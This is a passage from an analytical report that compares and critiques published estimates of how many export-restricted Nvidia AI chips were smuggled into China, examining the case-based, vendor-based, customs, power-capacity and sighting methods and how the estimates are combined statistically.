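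The list also overrepresents careless people. A security camera filmed Sun and another broker preparing dummy servers. In the Earthmade case, an alleged conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 servers in an order had gone to China. One of the three people accused over the failed Thai orders asked the seller to copy the other two into an email about a compliance review. The seller replied that one of them had a company based in China and that it was odd to see nobody from the Thai buyer copied in. People who avoid such mistakes are less likely to be indicted. Investigators may therefore be finding a large share of careless diversion but a small share of competent diversion, and the overall rate depends on the mix of the two, which nobody knows.

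Cases take time to become public, so counts of known cases are least complete for the most recent years. The Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, and charges came almost two and a half years later. Prosecutors took about as long to bring charges over the failed orders through Thailand. Lui's company allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in 2024, and the indictment came in September 2026. Epoch AI allows for this delay in general terms by listing unpublicised investigations among the reasons for a low detection rate. But if a typical case takes two years to emerge, a list from April 2026 covers 2024 much better than 2025, and applying a single detection rate to both years will make the growth between them look smaller than it was.

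The detection rate therefore has to be tied to a date. Adding the Earthmade case to the list and still dividing by 25 percent would raise the estimate by about 27,000 H100e. That increase is right only if 25 percent was too high in April, or if the case suggests more diversion than Epoch AI had allowed for. If 25 percent was a good estimate of the share of diverted chips that had come to light by April, the new case raises the detection rate and the total should not change.

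### Could overlapping lists show what is missing?

Ecologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same sum works with lists of smuggling schemes. If prosecutors know of A schemes, journalists independently know of B, and m schemes are on both lists, the estimated number of schemes is:

**total = A × B ÷ m**

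Suppose prosecutors know of ten schemes and journalists know of eight, with two in common. Prosecutors have found a quarter of the journalists' schemes, so presumably they have also found a quarter of all schemes, which would make the total 40. The method is appealing because it would replace a detection rate taken from tax evasion with one estimated from chip smuggling.

The method would not work well with the public evidence. The numbers are so small that one match instead of two in the example would double the total to 80. Matching is also difficult because prosecutors use labels such as "Company-1" for companies and journalists protect their sources. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that over $1 billion worth of AI chips had been smuggled into China in about three months, and its investigation repeatedly mentioned Supermicro machines. Epoch AI could not tell how many of those machines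 were the same servers that later appeared in the indictment.

The lists are not independent either, because journalists follow court cases and investigators read the news. Big schemes are also more likely to be on both lists. Both effects produce more matches than chance would, which makes the estimated total too low. The estimate could also be too high, because journalists in Chinese electronics markets and prosecutors in Texas may be looking at different parts of the trade. They would then share few cases even if together they had found most of them.

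Lists from other governments would help if their investigations started separately, as Taiwan's did. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore is looking into possible false declarations over server purchases. That inquiry also involves Supermicro, so a match with the American list would be weak evidence of how many schemes both had missed.

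A better test would compare machines instead of schemes. If someone could identify a reasonably random sample of restricted servers in China, the share that matched shipments in the known cases would be a direct estimate of the detection rate, and it would count chips, as the formula requires. Manufacturers' sales records could supply the serial numbers of the servers in those shipments, but the sample would be hard to get. The comparison would also have to use serial numbers stored in the hardware, since the Supermicro defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to move the stickers.

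## Estimating diversion from sellers and smuggling routes

Selling smuggled AI chips is legal inside China, so many of the sellers advertise. An analyst can therefore estimate diversion by counting the sellers and multiplying by the average number of chips each one sells. This method requires neither a list of court cases nor a detection rate, but nobody has measured how many chips the average seller handles in a year.

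Grunewald and Fist estimated chip diversion in 2024 with a Monte Carlo simulation, and others have since built on their estimate. The simulation covers the two routes described earlier, small purchases by many front companies and large purchases by a few cloud companies.

### The front-company route

Grunewald and Fist estimate this route from its Chinese end:

**chips smuggled = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor per year**

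The number of vendors comes from press reports. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers in China openly advertising banned Nvidia chips, and its reporters verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist's own search of Chinese websites found a similar number. They assume the true figure could be half or double that, and use a 90% interval of 38 to 150. The estimate of 70 would be too high if some advertisers have nothing to sell or run several storefronts, and too low if the biggest sellers don't advertise.

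Sales per vendor are much harder to estimate. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected imply an average of about 200 chips a year, but a few describe single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800. Journalists are more likely to hear about big orders, so a typical vendor probably sells less than those orders suggest. But the most professional smugglers may have escaped notice. Grunewald and Fist settle on a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

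The bottom of that range is about equal to the average from the news reports, so the model assumes the reports miss most of the trade. Together, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips a year at 200 each, but 900,000 at 12,000 each.

### Working it out by hand

If both inputs follow lognormal distributions, the square-root rule used above for the detection rate gives medians of about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips per vendor, or 118,000 chips a year.

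The spread of the estimate depends on the uncertainty in both the number of vendors and the sales per vendor. The interval for the number of vendors runs from half the median to double it, a factor of 2 either way. Epoch AI gives a 95% interval for sales per vendor, so the 90% interval is a little narrower, a factor of about 5.5 either way. The natural logarithm of the combined factor is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two factors' logarithms, 0.69 and 1.71. That comes to 1.84, so the combined factor is 6.3. Dividing and multiplying 118,000 by 6.3 gives a 90% interval of roughly 19,000 to 750,000 chips.

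This is close to the published result for both routes combined, which has a median of about 140,000 and a 90% interval that ChinaTalk reports as 17,500 to 780,000. The full simulation therefore adds little beyond what multiplying two rough ranges gives.

Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about sales per vendor. Fixing the number of vendors at 75 would still leave a range of 21,000 to 650,000 chips, while fixing sales at 1,565 chips per vendor would narrow it to between 59,000 and 235,000. The order books of a dozen typical vendors would therefore improve the estimate a great deal, but a better count of vendors would barely help.

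The estimate implies a fairly low diversion rate. Grunewald and Fist's model assumes that about a third of the chips were older A100s, so Epoch AI converts their median to 103,000 H100e. That is about 2 percent of the nearly 6 million H100e sold worldwide in 2024, with an interval from 0.2 to 10 percent.

### The cloud-company route

For the other route, Grunewald and Fist start from the buyers outside China:

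**chips smuggled = cloud companies acting as fronts × chips each buys per year × share sent to China**

They looked for mid-sized cloud companies in Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam and found about ten per country, including a few Chinese ones. They put the number of companies smuggling chips between one and ten, assuming that no more than a quarter would be smuggling because more would attract attention.

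Each firm buys between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year. The upper limit is based on how many a smuggler could order without making the news, since ByteDance and Alibaba's orders of around 100,000 had been reported. The share sent to China is between 40 and 99 percent. A firm that sent all its chips there might give itself away by using little electricity, having no customers or never asking for maintenance. Grunewald and Fist think it would need to keep at most half its chips to avoid detection.

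The first two inputs have lognormal ranges. The middle values are about three firms, 32,000 chips per firm and a diverted share of 70 percent, which multiply to around 70,000 chips a year.

Grunewald and Fist weight the two routes by how likely each is to have mattered. They give a 75 percent chance that only the front-company route was in serious use in 2024, and a 20 percent chance that both were. The remaining 5 percent covers the possibility that the whole framework is wrong, which they model as noise. They favour front companies because nearly all the press coverage was about them. If both routes were certainly in use, the median would be roughly 220,000 chips. With a 20 percent chance for the cloud companies, it is a little under 140,000, in line with the published figure.

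Later evidence suggests that 20 percent was too low. In both the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which dominate Epoch AI's list, a single firm bought on a huge scale. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that the servers sold to OBON, the Bangkok company in the Supermicro case, would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. He also cites a report by The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to two people who know her. That is more than the model's median for the entire trade in 2024, though the shipments may have taken several years and may overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

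The evidence against Megaspeed has weakened. Nvidia has said that after visits to more warehouses it identified "substantially" all of the company's chips, presumably including most of the 50,000 it had failed to find earlier. It has not said how many of the chips were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Adding the model's estimates for the two routes would also probably count some chips twice. The model counts the front-company route by sales in China and the cloud-company route by purchases abroad, but chips that a cloud company diverts also need a seller in China, and some of them probably go through the same vendors. A higher weight for cloud companies is therefore a better reason to expect more sales per vendor than to add another 70,000 chips to the total.

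### What the marketplace listings show

Grunewald and Fist also searched for banned chips on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum used as an informal marketplace, and on the Chinese shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. After checking the results by hand, they had 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips, as of December 2024.

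The listings show vendors' stock on one date, while the model's 140,000 is an estimate of sales over a year, so the listings don't confirm it. If vendors sold and replaced their stock every three months, 98,000 chips on hand would mean almost 400,000 sold in a year.

The stock figure itself is also unreliable. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and warn that some listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods. A seller who can obtain 1,200 chips from a supplier may advertise them as stock, and two sellers with the same supplier may advertise the same chips. Some of the A100s may have entered China legally before October 2022. The listings probably also miss large purchases, since large buyers tend to negotiate directly with suppliers instead of using shopping sites. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, and the data can support little more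 than that.

### Epoch AI's changes

Epoch AI used the vendor calculation for one side of its 2026 estimate, with several changes. The most important concerns differences between vendors. Grunewald and Fist draw one average sales figure and apply it to every vendor, so a simulation run can make all of them tiny or all of them huge. Epoch AI considers the resulting range unrealistically wide. Drawing a separate figure for each vendor would make the range unrealistically narrow, because high and low draws would cancel out. For 75 vendors with the same inputs, the 90% interval would be only about 150,000 to 260,000 chips.

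Epoch AI compromises by giving each vendor its own random variation and adding a shared shock that raises or lowers sales across the whole market. The shared shock makes sense because vendors depend on the same supply and are subject to the same rules. A new export ban, for example, affects all of them at once.

Giving each vendor its own draw also raises the median, because a few very large sellers turn up in almost every run and pull the total up. With fully separate draws, the median would be about 200,000 chips instead of 118,000, even though the mean is the same. Epoch AI's version lies in between, so part of the difference between its results and Grunewald and Fist's comes from the statistical method and not from new evidence about smuggling.

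For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because journalists had published fewer counts. It kept the same range for sales per vendor except during the H20 ban, from April to July, when demand for smuggled chips rose. For those months, it assumed that one vendor in a hundred sold at a rate of more than 40,000 chips a year. It based this on Gate of the Era, a reseller that the Financial Times reported had sold almost $400 million worth of chips during the ban. At Epoch AI's conversion of about 24,000 chips per billion dollars, that is 9,600 chips in roughly three months, or 38,000 a year.

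The last correction is for chips that never pass through a broker because the end user arranges the import itself. Epoch AI assumes that brokers handle 82 percent of smuggled chips, with a 90 percent interval of 57 to 96 percent. Scaling up for the remainder raises the estimate by 22 percent at the 82 percent figure. Epoch AI bases this assumption on China's large open market in these chips and on the fact that every known case of diversion involved a middleman. The second reason is weak because, as Epoch AI itself says, journalists would find it harder to learn about schemes run entirely inside one company.

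With these changes, the median for 2024 and 2025 together is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI blends this with its case-based estimate of 530,000 to reach the 660,000 quoted earlier.

### One indictment and ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025

ChinaTalk took Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, accounting for the H20 ban, the arrival of the more powerful Blackwell chips and the Financial Times report of $1 billion in sales. The median was 240,000 H100e. After prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound on smuggling, which increased the median to 312,000, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000.

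Raising the lower bound was reasonable, because very low national totals are hard to believe if a single scheme may have moved more than 100,000 H100e. But a 30 percent jump after one news story suggests that the interval is too narrow. Its upper bound is only about three times its lower bound, while the ratio for Epoch AI's 2025 interval is almost seven. After the revision, ChinaTalk's estimate also rests partly on the same court case as the estimates in the previous section, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

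ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e through 2025 may also be slightly too high given its own assumptions. ChinaTalk counts the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e each, reasoning that smugglers prefer the best chips. With Grunewald and Fist's mix of A100s and H100s, the total would be about 415,000.

### How the 2023 forecast turned out

This approach has a short track record. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) gave a median estimate of 5,500 chips that smugglers could divert in 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 150 to 200,000, if they tried to do so on a large scale and the United States took no new countermeasures. Later the same month, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, 2023) estimated that smuggling could reach thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. In 2025, Fist and Grunewald recalled that they had given a 50 percent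 chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for 2024 is eleven times as high.

The inputs show where the models differ. These are the central values:

| Input | 2023 model (for 2025) | 2025 model (for 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms on the front-company route | about 64 front companies abroad | about 75 vendors in China |
| Chips per firm per year | 100 | 1,565 |
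| Cloud companies acting as fronts | 2 | 3 |
| Chips each cloud company buys per year | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| Share the cloud companies divert | 80% | 70% |

The 64 front companies come from 21 official Nvidia distributors, a growth factor of 1.7, a 60 percent chance that a given distributor sells to smugglers, and three front companies per distributor. (At 100 chips each they would buy about 6,400 chips. The published median for this route is only 1,500, so the simulation must combine the inputs in a more complicated way.)

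The number of firms hardly changed between the two models, but the number of chips per firm rose sixteenfold. Grunewald and Aird had reasoned that distributors don't keep much stock and that small orders would help front companies avoid attention. By 2024, journalists were describing single orders of more than 2,000 chips. Grunewald and Aird had also lowered their overall estimate, partly because they felt large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks. If the later figures are roughly right, that adjustment made the forecast less accurate.

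The rules also changed. In early October 2023, Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 legally, and Grunewald and Aird thought there would be almost no smuggling of A100s and H100s if enough of these legal chips were available. BIS banned the A800 and H800 less than two weeks after their paper came out. The forecasters were right that smuggling would grow. CNAS put smuggling in 2023 at hundreds of chips, perhaps low thousands, and expected it to increase as the gap between legal and banned chips widened.

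The 140,000 is itself an estimate, from a model that Grunewald helped to write on both occasions, so the forecast was not necessarily wrong by a factor of eleven. Nobody has counted the chips that arrived in 2024, and trade records are no help at this scale. C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the price of about $30,000 per chip that Chinese universities paid in C4ADS's procurement records, those shipments would amount to around 440 chips.

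Known cases are a better check. The ten smaller entries in Epoch AI's list add up to about 28,000 chips over 2024 and 2025, or 14,000 a year. This total excludes Supermicro, Megaspeed and all undetected chips. Most of the entries are allegations, but 12,500 was very probably too low an estimate for 2024. It is unclear whether it was too low by a factor of three or a factor of twenty. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which Tom's Hardware converts to at least 1.5 million chips, would suggest that the 2025 models' estimates are also too low.

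The wide intervals were more useful than the medians. A lognormal curve fitted to Grunewald and Aird's interval gives about a 4 percent chance of more than 140,000 chips in 2025, so a policymaker who planned only for the median of 5,500 would have ignored a possibility that the model allowed for. Even so, the interval was probably too narrow, since Epoch AI's median for 2025, 280,000 chips, is above its upper bound.

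The same mistake could easily happen again. These models take their sales figures from past reporting, so they underestimate order sizes when the trade is growing quickly. Epoch AI's model for 2025 still uses the 2024 range for sales per vendor, except in the months of the H20 ban. If vendors grew during the year, its estimate is too low for the same reason the 2023 forecast was.

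## Cross-checking and combining the estimates

The case-based and seller-based estimates each depend on an input that nobody has measured. An analyst can partly check both results against figures unrelated to smuggling: how many chips a company imported, how many it installed, and how much electricity it had available to run them.

### Imports minus installed chips

A balance check subtracts the chips that inspectors find at a company's sites from the chips the company imported:

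**missing chips = imported − found installed − in storage, in transit or lawfully resold**

The best-known example is Megaspeed, which imported 136,000 chips. Nvidia catalogued 86,000 of them, leaving the 50,000 missing chips in Epoch AI's list. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg took the import figure from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, which showed at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between Megaspeed's founding in 2023 and November 2025.

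That subtraction leaves out the last term of the formula. One batch of Blackwell chips had arrived only a month before Bloomberg's report, according to Crypto News Navigator, so some of the missing chips may still have been in boxes. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. If that is correct, the gap would be almost nothing.

The gap may also be larger for the newest chips than for all chips combined. More than half of the imports, or at least 68,000 chips, were Blackwells, but Crypto News Navigator reports that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand. More than 60,000 Blackwells would be missing, which exceeds the entire gap in the totals. For the totals to add up, Nvidia must have found over 80,000 older chips, although the customs data show that fewer than 68,000 were imported. Either the two counts come from different dates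 or some of the chips on site never appeared in those customs records. A balance check should therefore compare each model separately, because a surplus of older chips can mask a shortage of the ones smugglers most want.

The result also depends on which companies the check covers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, The Information found that another $2 billion worth of chips went through Speedmatrix, a related firm, and put the whole network's purchases at around $7.5 billion. Dividing that by the 240,000 chips that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, allegedly helped move into China gives about $31,000, a normal price for a chip, so the 240,000 may be everything the network bought. If it is, the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued outside China must be subtracted, leaving at most 154,000. But The Information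 describes the 240,000 as mostly H100s and H200s, which doesn't fit Megaspeed's mainly Blackwell imports, so the two figures may cover different purchases.

Contracts are a poor substitute for import records. Reuters reviewed internal documents in which Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for 2024 and 2025, nearly three times its known imports. As Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* explains, these include customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans as well as equipment orders, and they do not show hardware reaching China. Announced deals can also mislead. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) describes Aolani Cloud's plan to install $2.5 billion worth of chips for ByteDance. Aolani said it was running about $100 million worth at the time. Treating the plan as a record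 of imports would have made 96 percent of the chips appear to be missing.

The authorities have not said how many of Megaspeed's chips they think went to China. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. According to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on 16 November 2026 announced no charges against the company. The US government blacklisted it a week later over possible diversion. Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000 chips still looks reasonable.

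### Purchases against electricity

A capacity check asks whether a buyer has enough power to run what it bought:

**chips a buyer can run = power available ÷ power needed per chip**

OBON, the Bangkok company that reporters have identified as the buyer in the Supermicro case, is a good test. In a 2024 press release carried by APAC CIO Outlook, it announced clusters of H100s in a Bangkok data centre with 16,000 petaflops of 8-bit computing power. An H100 performs about 2 petaflops, or about 4 by a common marketing figure that assumes half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, so the announcement covers about 4,000 to 8,000 chips.

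Epoch AI estimates that OBON bought about 80,000 chips. If half were H200s, which draw 700 watts each, and half were B200s, which draw 1,000 watts each, the chips alone would draw 68 megawatts, and a data centre to house them would need about twice that. The clusters OBON announced would need only 6 to 11 megawatts.

Part of the gap could be explained innocently if OBON sold servers to Siam AI, a Thai cloud company, because those servers would be missing from OBON's own sites but still in Thailand. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports that the two companies were closely linked and that Siam AI's chief executive had also run OBON until at least May 2024. A person familiar with Siam AI's operations told Bloomberg that OBON was one of several companies that supplied it with servers in Thailand. But to account for the whole gap,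 Siam AI would need room for more than 70,000 chips, or about 120 megawatts, a large part of Thailand's total capacity. The capacity check therefore supports the prosecutors' claim that most of the servers went elsewhere, though it can't show where. Alibaba, which Bloomberg named as one of the final customers, denies any business ties with OBON or Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*.

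The same check is much weaker for a whole region. *The Data Center Empire in Malaysia*, an analysis of trade data published on Substack, estimates that Singapore and Malaysia imported $13 billion to $15 billion of Nvidia chips in the first four months of 2026, enough to fill 0.5 to 0.7 gigawatts of data centres. In a 2025 newsletter, SemiAnalysis counted about 3 gigawatts under construction in Malaysia alone. Those data centres could hold imports at this rate for well over a year, so the comparison gives no sign of diversion.

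Comparing chip imports with data centre capacity would be unlikely to reveal diversion. A diverted batch of 50,000 B200s would have needed about 0.1 gigawatts, half the width of the import estimate's range. The capacity figure also includes buildings under construction, which can't run chips yet. A better check would compare imports with the electricity that finished data centres use, month by month.

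### When two customs offices disagree

The exporting and importing countries both record a shipment, so an analyst can compare their figures. In the most relevant example, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. One would expect this gap if smugglers disguised the servers when they left Malaysia and declared them correctly in China, where importing them was not a crime.

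But ordinary differences in record-keeping can produce the same kind of gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. If a Malaysian server travels to China through Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Freight and insurance widen the gap a little, because importers generally include them in the value of the goods and exporters leave them out. Comparing China's imports from Malaysia with Malaysia's combined exports to China, Singapore and Hong Kong would show how much of the $3 billion gap this routing explains.

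The categories are also too broad. 3DTested notes that customs codes can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of "GPUs" in the first four months of 2025, according to Taiwanese government data reported in TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). At $31,000 per chip, that would be about 208,000 AI chips. But Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, cites Epoch AI data that put Malaysia's imports of Nvidia AI chips at 275,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. A good part of the $6.45 billion probably paid for other hardware, though it is also possible that imports slumped after April.

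Records of individual shipments, such as the 50 that C4ADS traced, avoid some of these problems but have others. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth of chips in a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. If C4ADS included that day's trade in its $13.4 million total, that day accounts for about 65 percent of the value recorded over three years, so the data are weak evidence of trends. Some expensive shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance, and others had suspiciously round values. An odd route can also have a lawful explanation, since Vietnam has chip-testing facilities and a chip may make several trips before it reaches a customer.

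### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

By far the highest estimate is SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts, from November 2026. It comes from a model that tracks where AI chips go after production, and it leaves out chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules, such as the H800 and H20. The implied total depends on whether the figure covers the chips alone, as Tom's Hardware assumed, or whole data centres:

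| What the 1.5 GW covers | If all are H200s | If all are B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 2.1 million chips (2.1 million H100e) | 1.5 million chips (3.8 million H100e) |
| Whole data centres | 1.1 million chips (1.1 million H100e) | 0.75 million chips (1.9 million H100e) |

One reason to prefer the bottom row is that SemiAnalysis gave the capacity of Malaysian data centres as "critical IT" power, which covers servers and networking but not cooling. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H200 server at about 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1,300 watts per chip. If SemiAnalysis also used critical IT power for China, the totals would be only slightly above those in the bottom row.

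The other reason is cost. At $31,000 each, the chips in the top row would have cost $47 billion to $66 billion. That equals 13 to 19 months of Singapore and Malaysia's combined imports at the pace of early 2026, and those imports also supplied large data centres that are known to be running. Those in the bottom row would have cost $23 billion to $33 billion, which is still very large but easier to believe. Neither argument is conclusive, since chips also reach China through Taiwan, Japan, India and Thailand.

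Much of the remaining gap from the other estimates comes from their different end dates. Epoch AI's total stops at the end of 2025. If yearly diversion tripled again in 2026, as Epoch AI's median estimates suggest it did in 2025, the cumulative total would have reached about 2 million H100e by late November, slightly above the bottom row. Nobody knows whether diversion grew that fast, and Epoch AI suggests that looser export rules and the break-up of several large smuggling operations may have slowed it.

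The 1.5 gigawatts may also include some lawful imports. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, while they were still legal. SemiAnalysis's stated exclusion doesn't cover these chips, because Nvidia did not design the A100 to comply with export rules. But at 400 watts each, they would draw only about 0.08 gigawatts, or about 5 percent of the total.

SemiAnalysis's claim that the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion would carry weight if the department confirmed it, because the department can demand records from Nvidia and its customers. But its November statement with the Justice Department gives no national total, only billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors in six investigations involving seventeen defendants. That figure is compatible with every estimate discussed here, since all of them allow for smuggling that nobody has prosecuted.

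### Sightings in China

The most direct evidence of diversion is a restricted chip in China. C4ADS found at least 56 such chips, worth $1.7 million, in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. The institutions bought them through companies without credentials, as part of much larger contracts. Most of the institutions have ties to the government or the defence industry.

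Bloomberg found a rack with 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips in a Shanghai data centre. The owner had offered it as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan, and the lender's filings gave a serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. With the buyer's name, investigators could have traced the diversion to a particular sale and to the checks that failed to stop it.

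The 32 B300s on China Telecom's network are weaker evidence. The security firm Lava found them through Nvidia server-monitoring software that outsiders can sometimes reach without a password. Tom's Hardware notes that Lava could not tell where the chips were. They may be in China, or in a data centre abroad connected to the same network, in which case they may not have been smuggled.

Together these are 160 chips, about one for every 3,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate. To estimate a total from sightings, an analyst needs to know what share of the chips the search could have found. The 32 chips Lava found would imply a total of 32,000 if its scan could see one in every 1,000 restricted chips in China, or 320,000 if it could see one in 10,000. Nobody has published this share for Lava's scan, the purchasing records or the loan filings.

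The sightings are more useful for judging which chips reach China. Two of the three involve Blackwells, including the rack, which weighs about 1,500 kilograms. Jensen Huang once said that such machines were too big to smuggle. The sightings fit Epoch AI's assumption that Blackwells were about half the chips diverted in 2025 better than they fit ChinaTalk's lower share. But three sightings are a very small sample, and reporters have most reason to look for the newest chips.

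### What China's total computing power implies

ChinaTalk estimated China's total computing power in two ways. The supply-side estimate, which added up lawful imports, domestic production, smuggled chips and remote access, was about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also got about 2.8 million. He and the analyst who made the supply-side estimate compared results only after both had finished.

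This supports the total but provides almost no evidence about smuggling. ChinaTalk's sources other than smuggling add up to 2.39 million H100e. Subtracting that from Corvino's demand estimate of 2.8 million leaves 410,000 for smuggling, close to ChinaTalk's own figure of 452,000. But if demand were 20 percent lower, the remainder would be negative, and if it were 20 percent higher, the remainder would be nearly a million. ChinaTalk's range for remote access, 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, is enough on its own to move the remainder from about 840,000 to below zero. ChinaTalk says it would be shocked if either total were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

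A figure for chips inside China would avoid the uncertainty about remote access. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, somewhat below the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's estimates imply for chips in the country. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000 H100e, less than ChinaTalk's estimate for domestic chips alone. The official figure may also exclude smuggled chips.

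### Comparing the totals

The published estimates cover different periods and use different units. Epoch AI has converted the CNAS figure (Grunewald and Fist's estimate) to H100e and added it to ChinaTalk's for 2025 to get a chip count through that year:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
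| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| SemiAnalysis, if data-centre power | to November 2026 | 0.75–1.1 million | 1.1–1.9 million (no interval given) |
| SemiAnalysis, if chip power | to November 2026 | 1.5–2.1 million | 2.1–3.8 million (no interval given) |

The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's median is 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 54 percent higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes more Blackwells. For 2024, Epoch AI's median is about 24 percent higher than CNAS's in chips but 54 percent higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes fewer A100s. Better evidence on the mix of models would bring the estimates closer together, even without new evidence on the number of smugglers.

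### How Epoch AI combines its two models

Epoch AI reaches its estimate of 660,000 H100e by combining its case-based model, which has a median of 530,000, with its seller-based model, which has a median of 700,000. In each run of the simulation, it draws one total from each model and averages the two. For example, if it draws 300,000 from the case-based model and 1.5 million from the seller-based model, it records 900,000.

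The report also calls this a weighted blend with more weight on the cases, but does not give the weights. Fitting lognormal curves to the two models' published 90% intervals suggests a median of about 680,000 with equal weights and about 660,000 with a 60 to 40 split in favour of the cases. The interval is nearly the same either way, so the weights are not a serious concern.

A bigger problem is that averaging narrows the interval. A very high draw from one model is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other, so extreme averages are rare. The upper end of Epoch AI's combined interval is only 5.5 times the lower end, compared with about 9 times for the cases and 10 times for the sellers. Averaging also raises the median. For example, the average of a draw three times the median and a draw one third of the median is 1.67 times the median.

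Both models estimate the same number. If the one based on cases gives 300,000 and the one based on sellers gives 1.5 million, at least one of them is badly wrong, and that is no reason to think the true number is their average, 900,000.

Two independent estimates of the same number can justify a narrower range, since each rules out some values that the other allows. But Epoch AI's two models are not fully independent. Five cases appear in both its list of diverted chips and its list of resale evidence. They include orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, the same sizes as the large orders Grunewald and Fist considered when they set the range for sales per vendor. Both models also presumably convert chips to H100e with similar assumptions about the share of Blackwells, so an error in that share would skew both results in the same direction.

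An alternative is a mixture. In each run, the simulation picks one of the two models at random and keeps its draw unchanged. This allows for the possibility that either model is right and the other wrong, and it preserves the full spread of both. The curves fitted to Epoch AI's ranges give these results for different methods:

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's published average | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
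| Average, if both models err together | 615,000 | 205,000–1.95 million |
| Equal mixture | 610,000 | 200,000–1.9 million |
| Full combination of independent evidence | 605,000 | 275,000–1.3 million |

The medians differ by less than 10 percent, so the choice of method hardly affects the single best guess, but it has more effect on the ends of the interval. Averaging with fully shared errors gives almost the same interval as the mixture, so Epoch AI's narrower range comes from treating the two models' errors as independent. The mixture's interval is probably a little too wide, because it never narrows when two partly independent models agree. Since these models have so much in common, an interval that is slightly too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

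The choice between the average and the mixture affects one of Epoch AI's main conclusions, that more than 300,000 H100e almost certainly reached China. The models make a total that high likely, but not almost certain. The chance of a lower total is only about 6 percent under the average, but about 15 percent under the mixture, 11 percent under the seller-based model alone, and 20 percent under the case-based model alone.

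### Reporting the result

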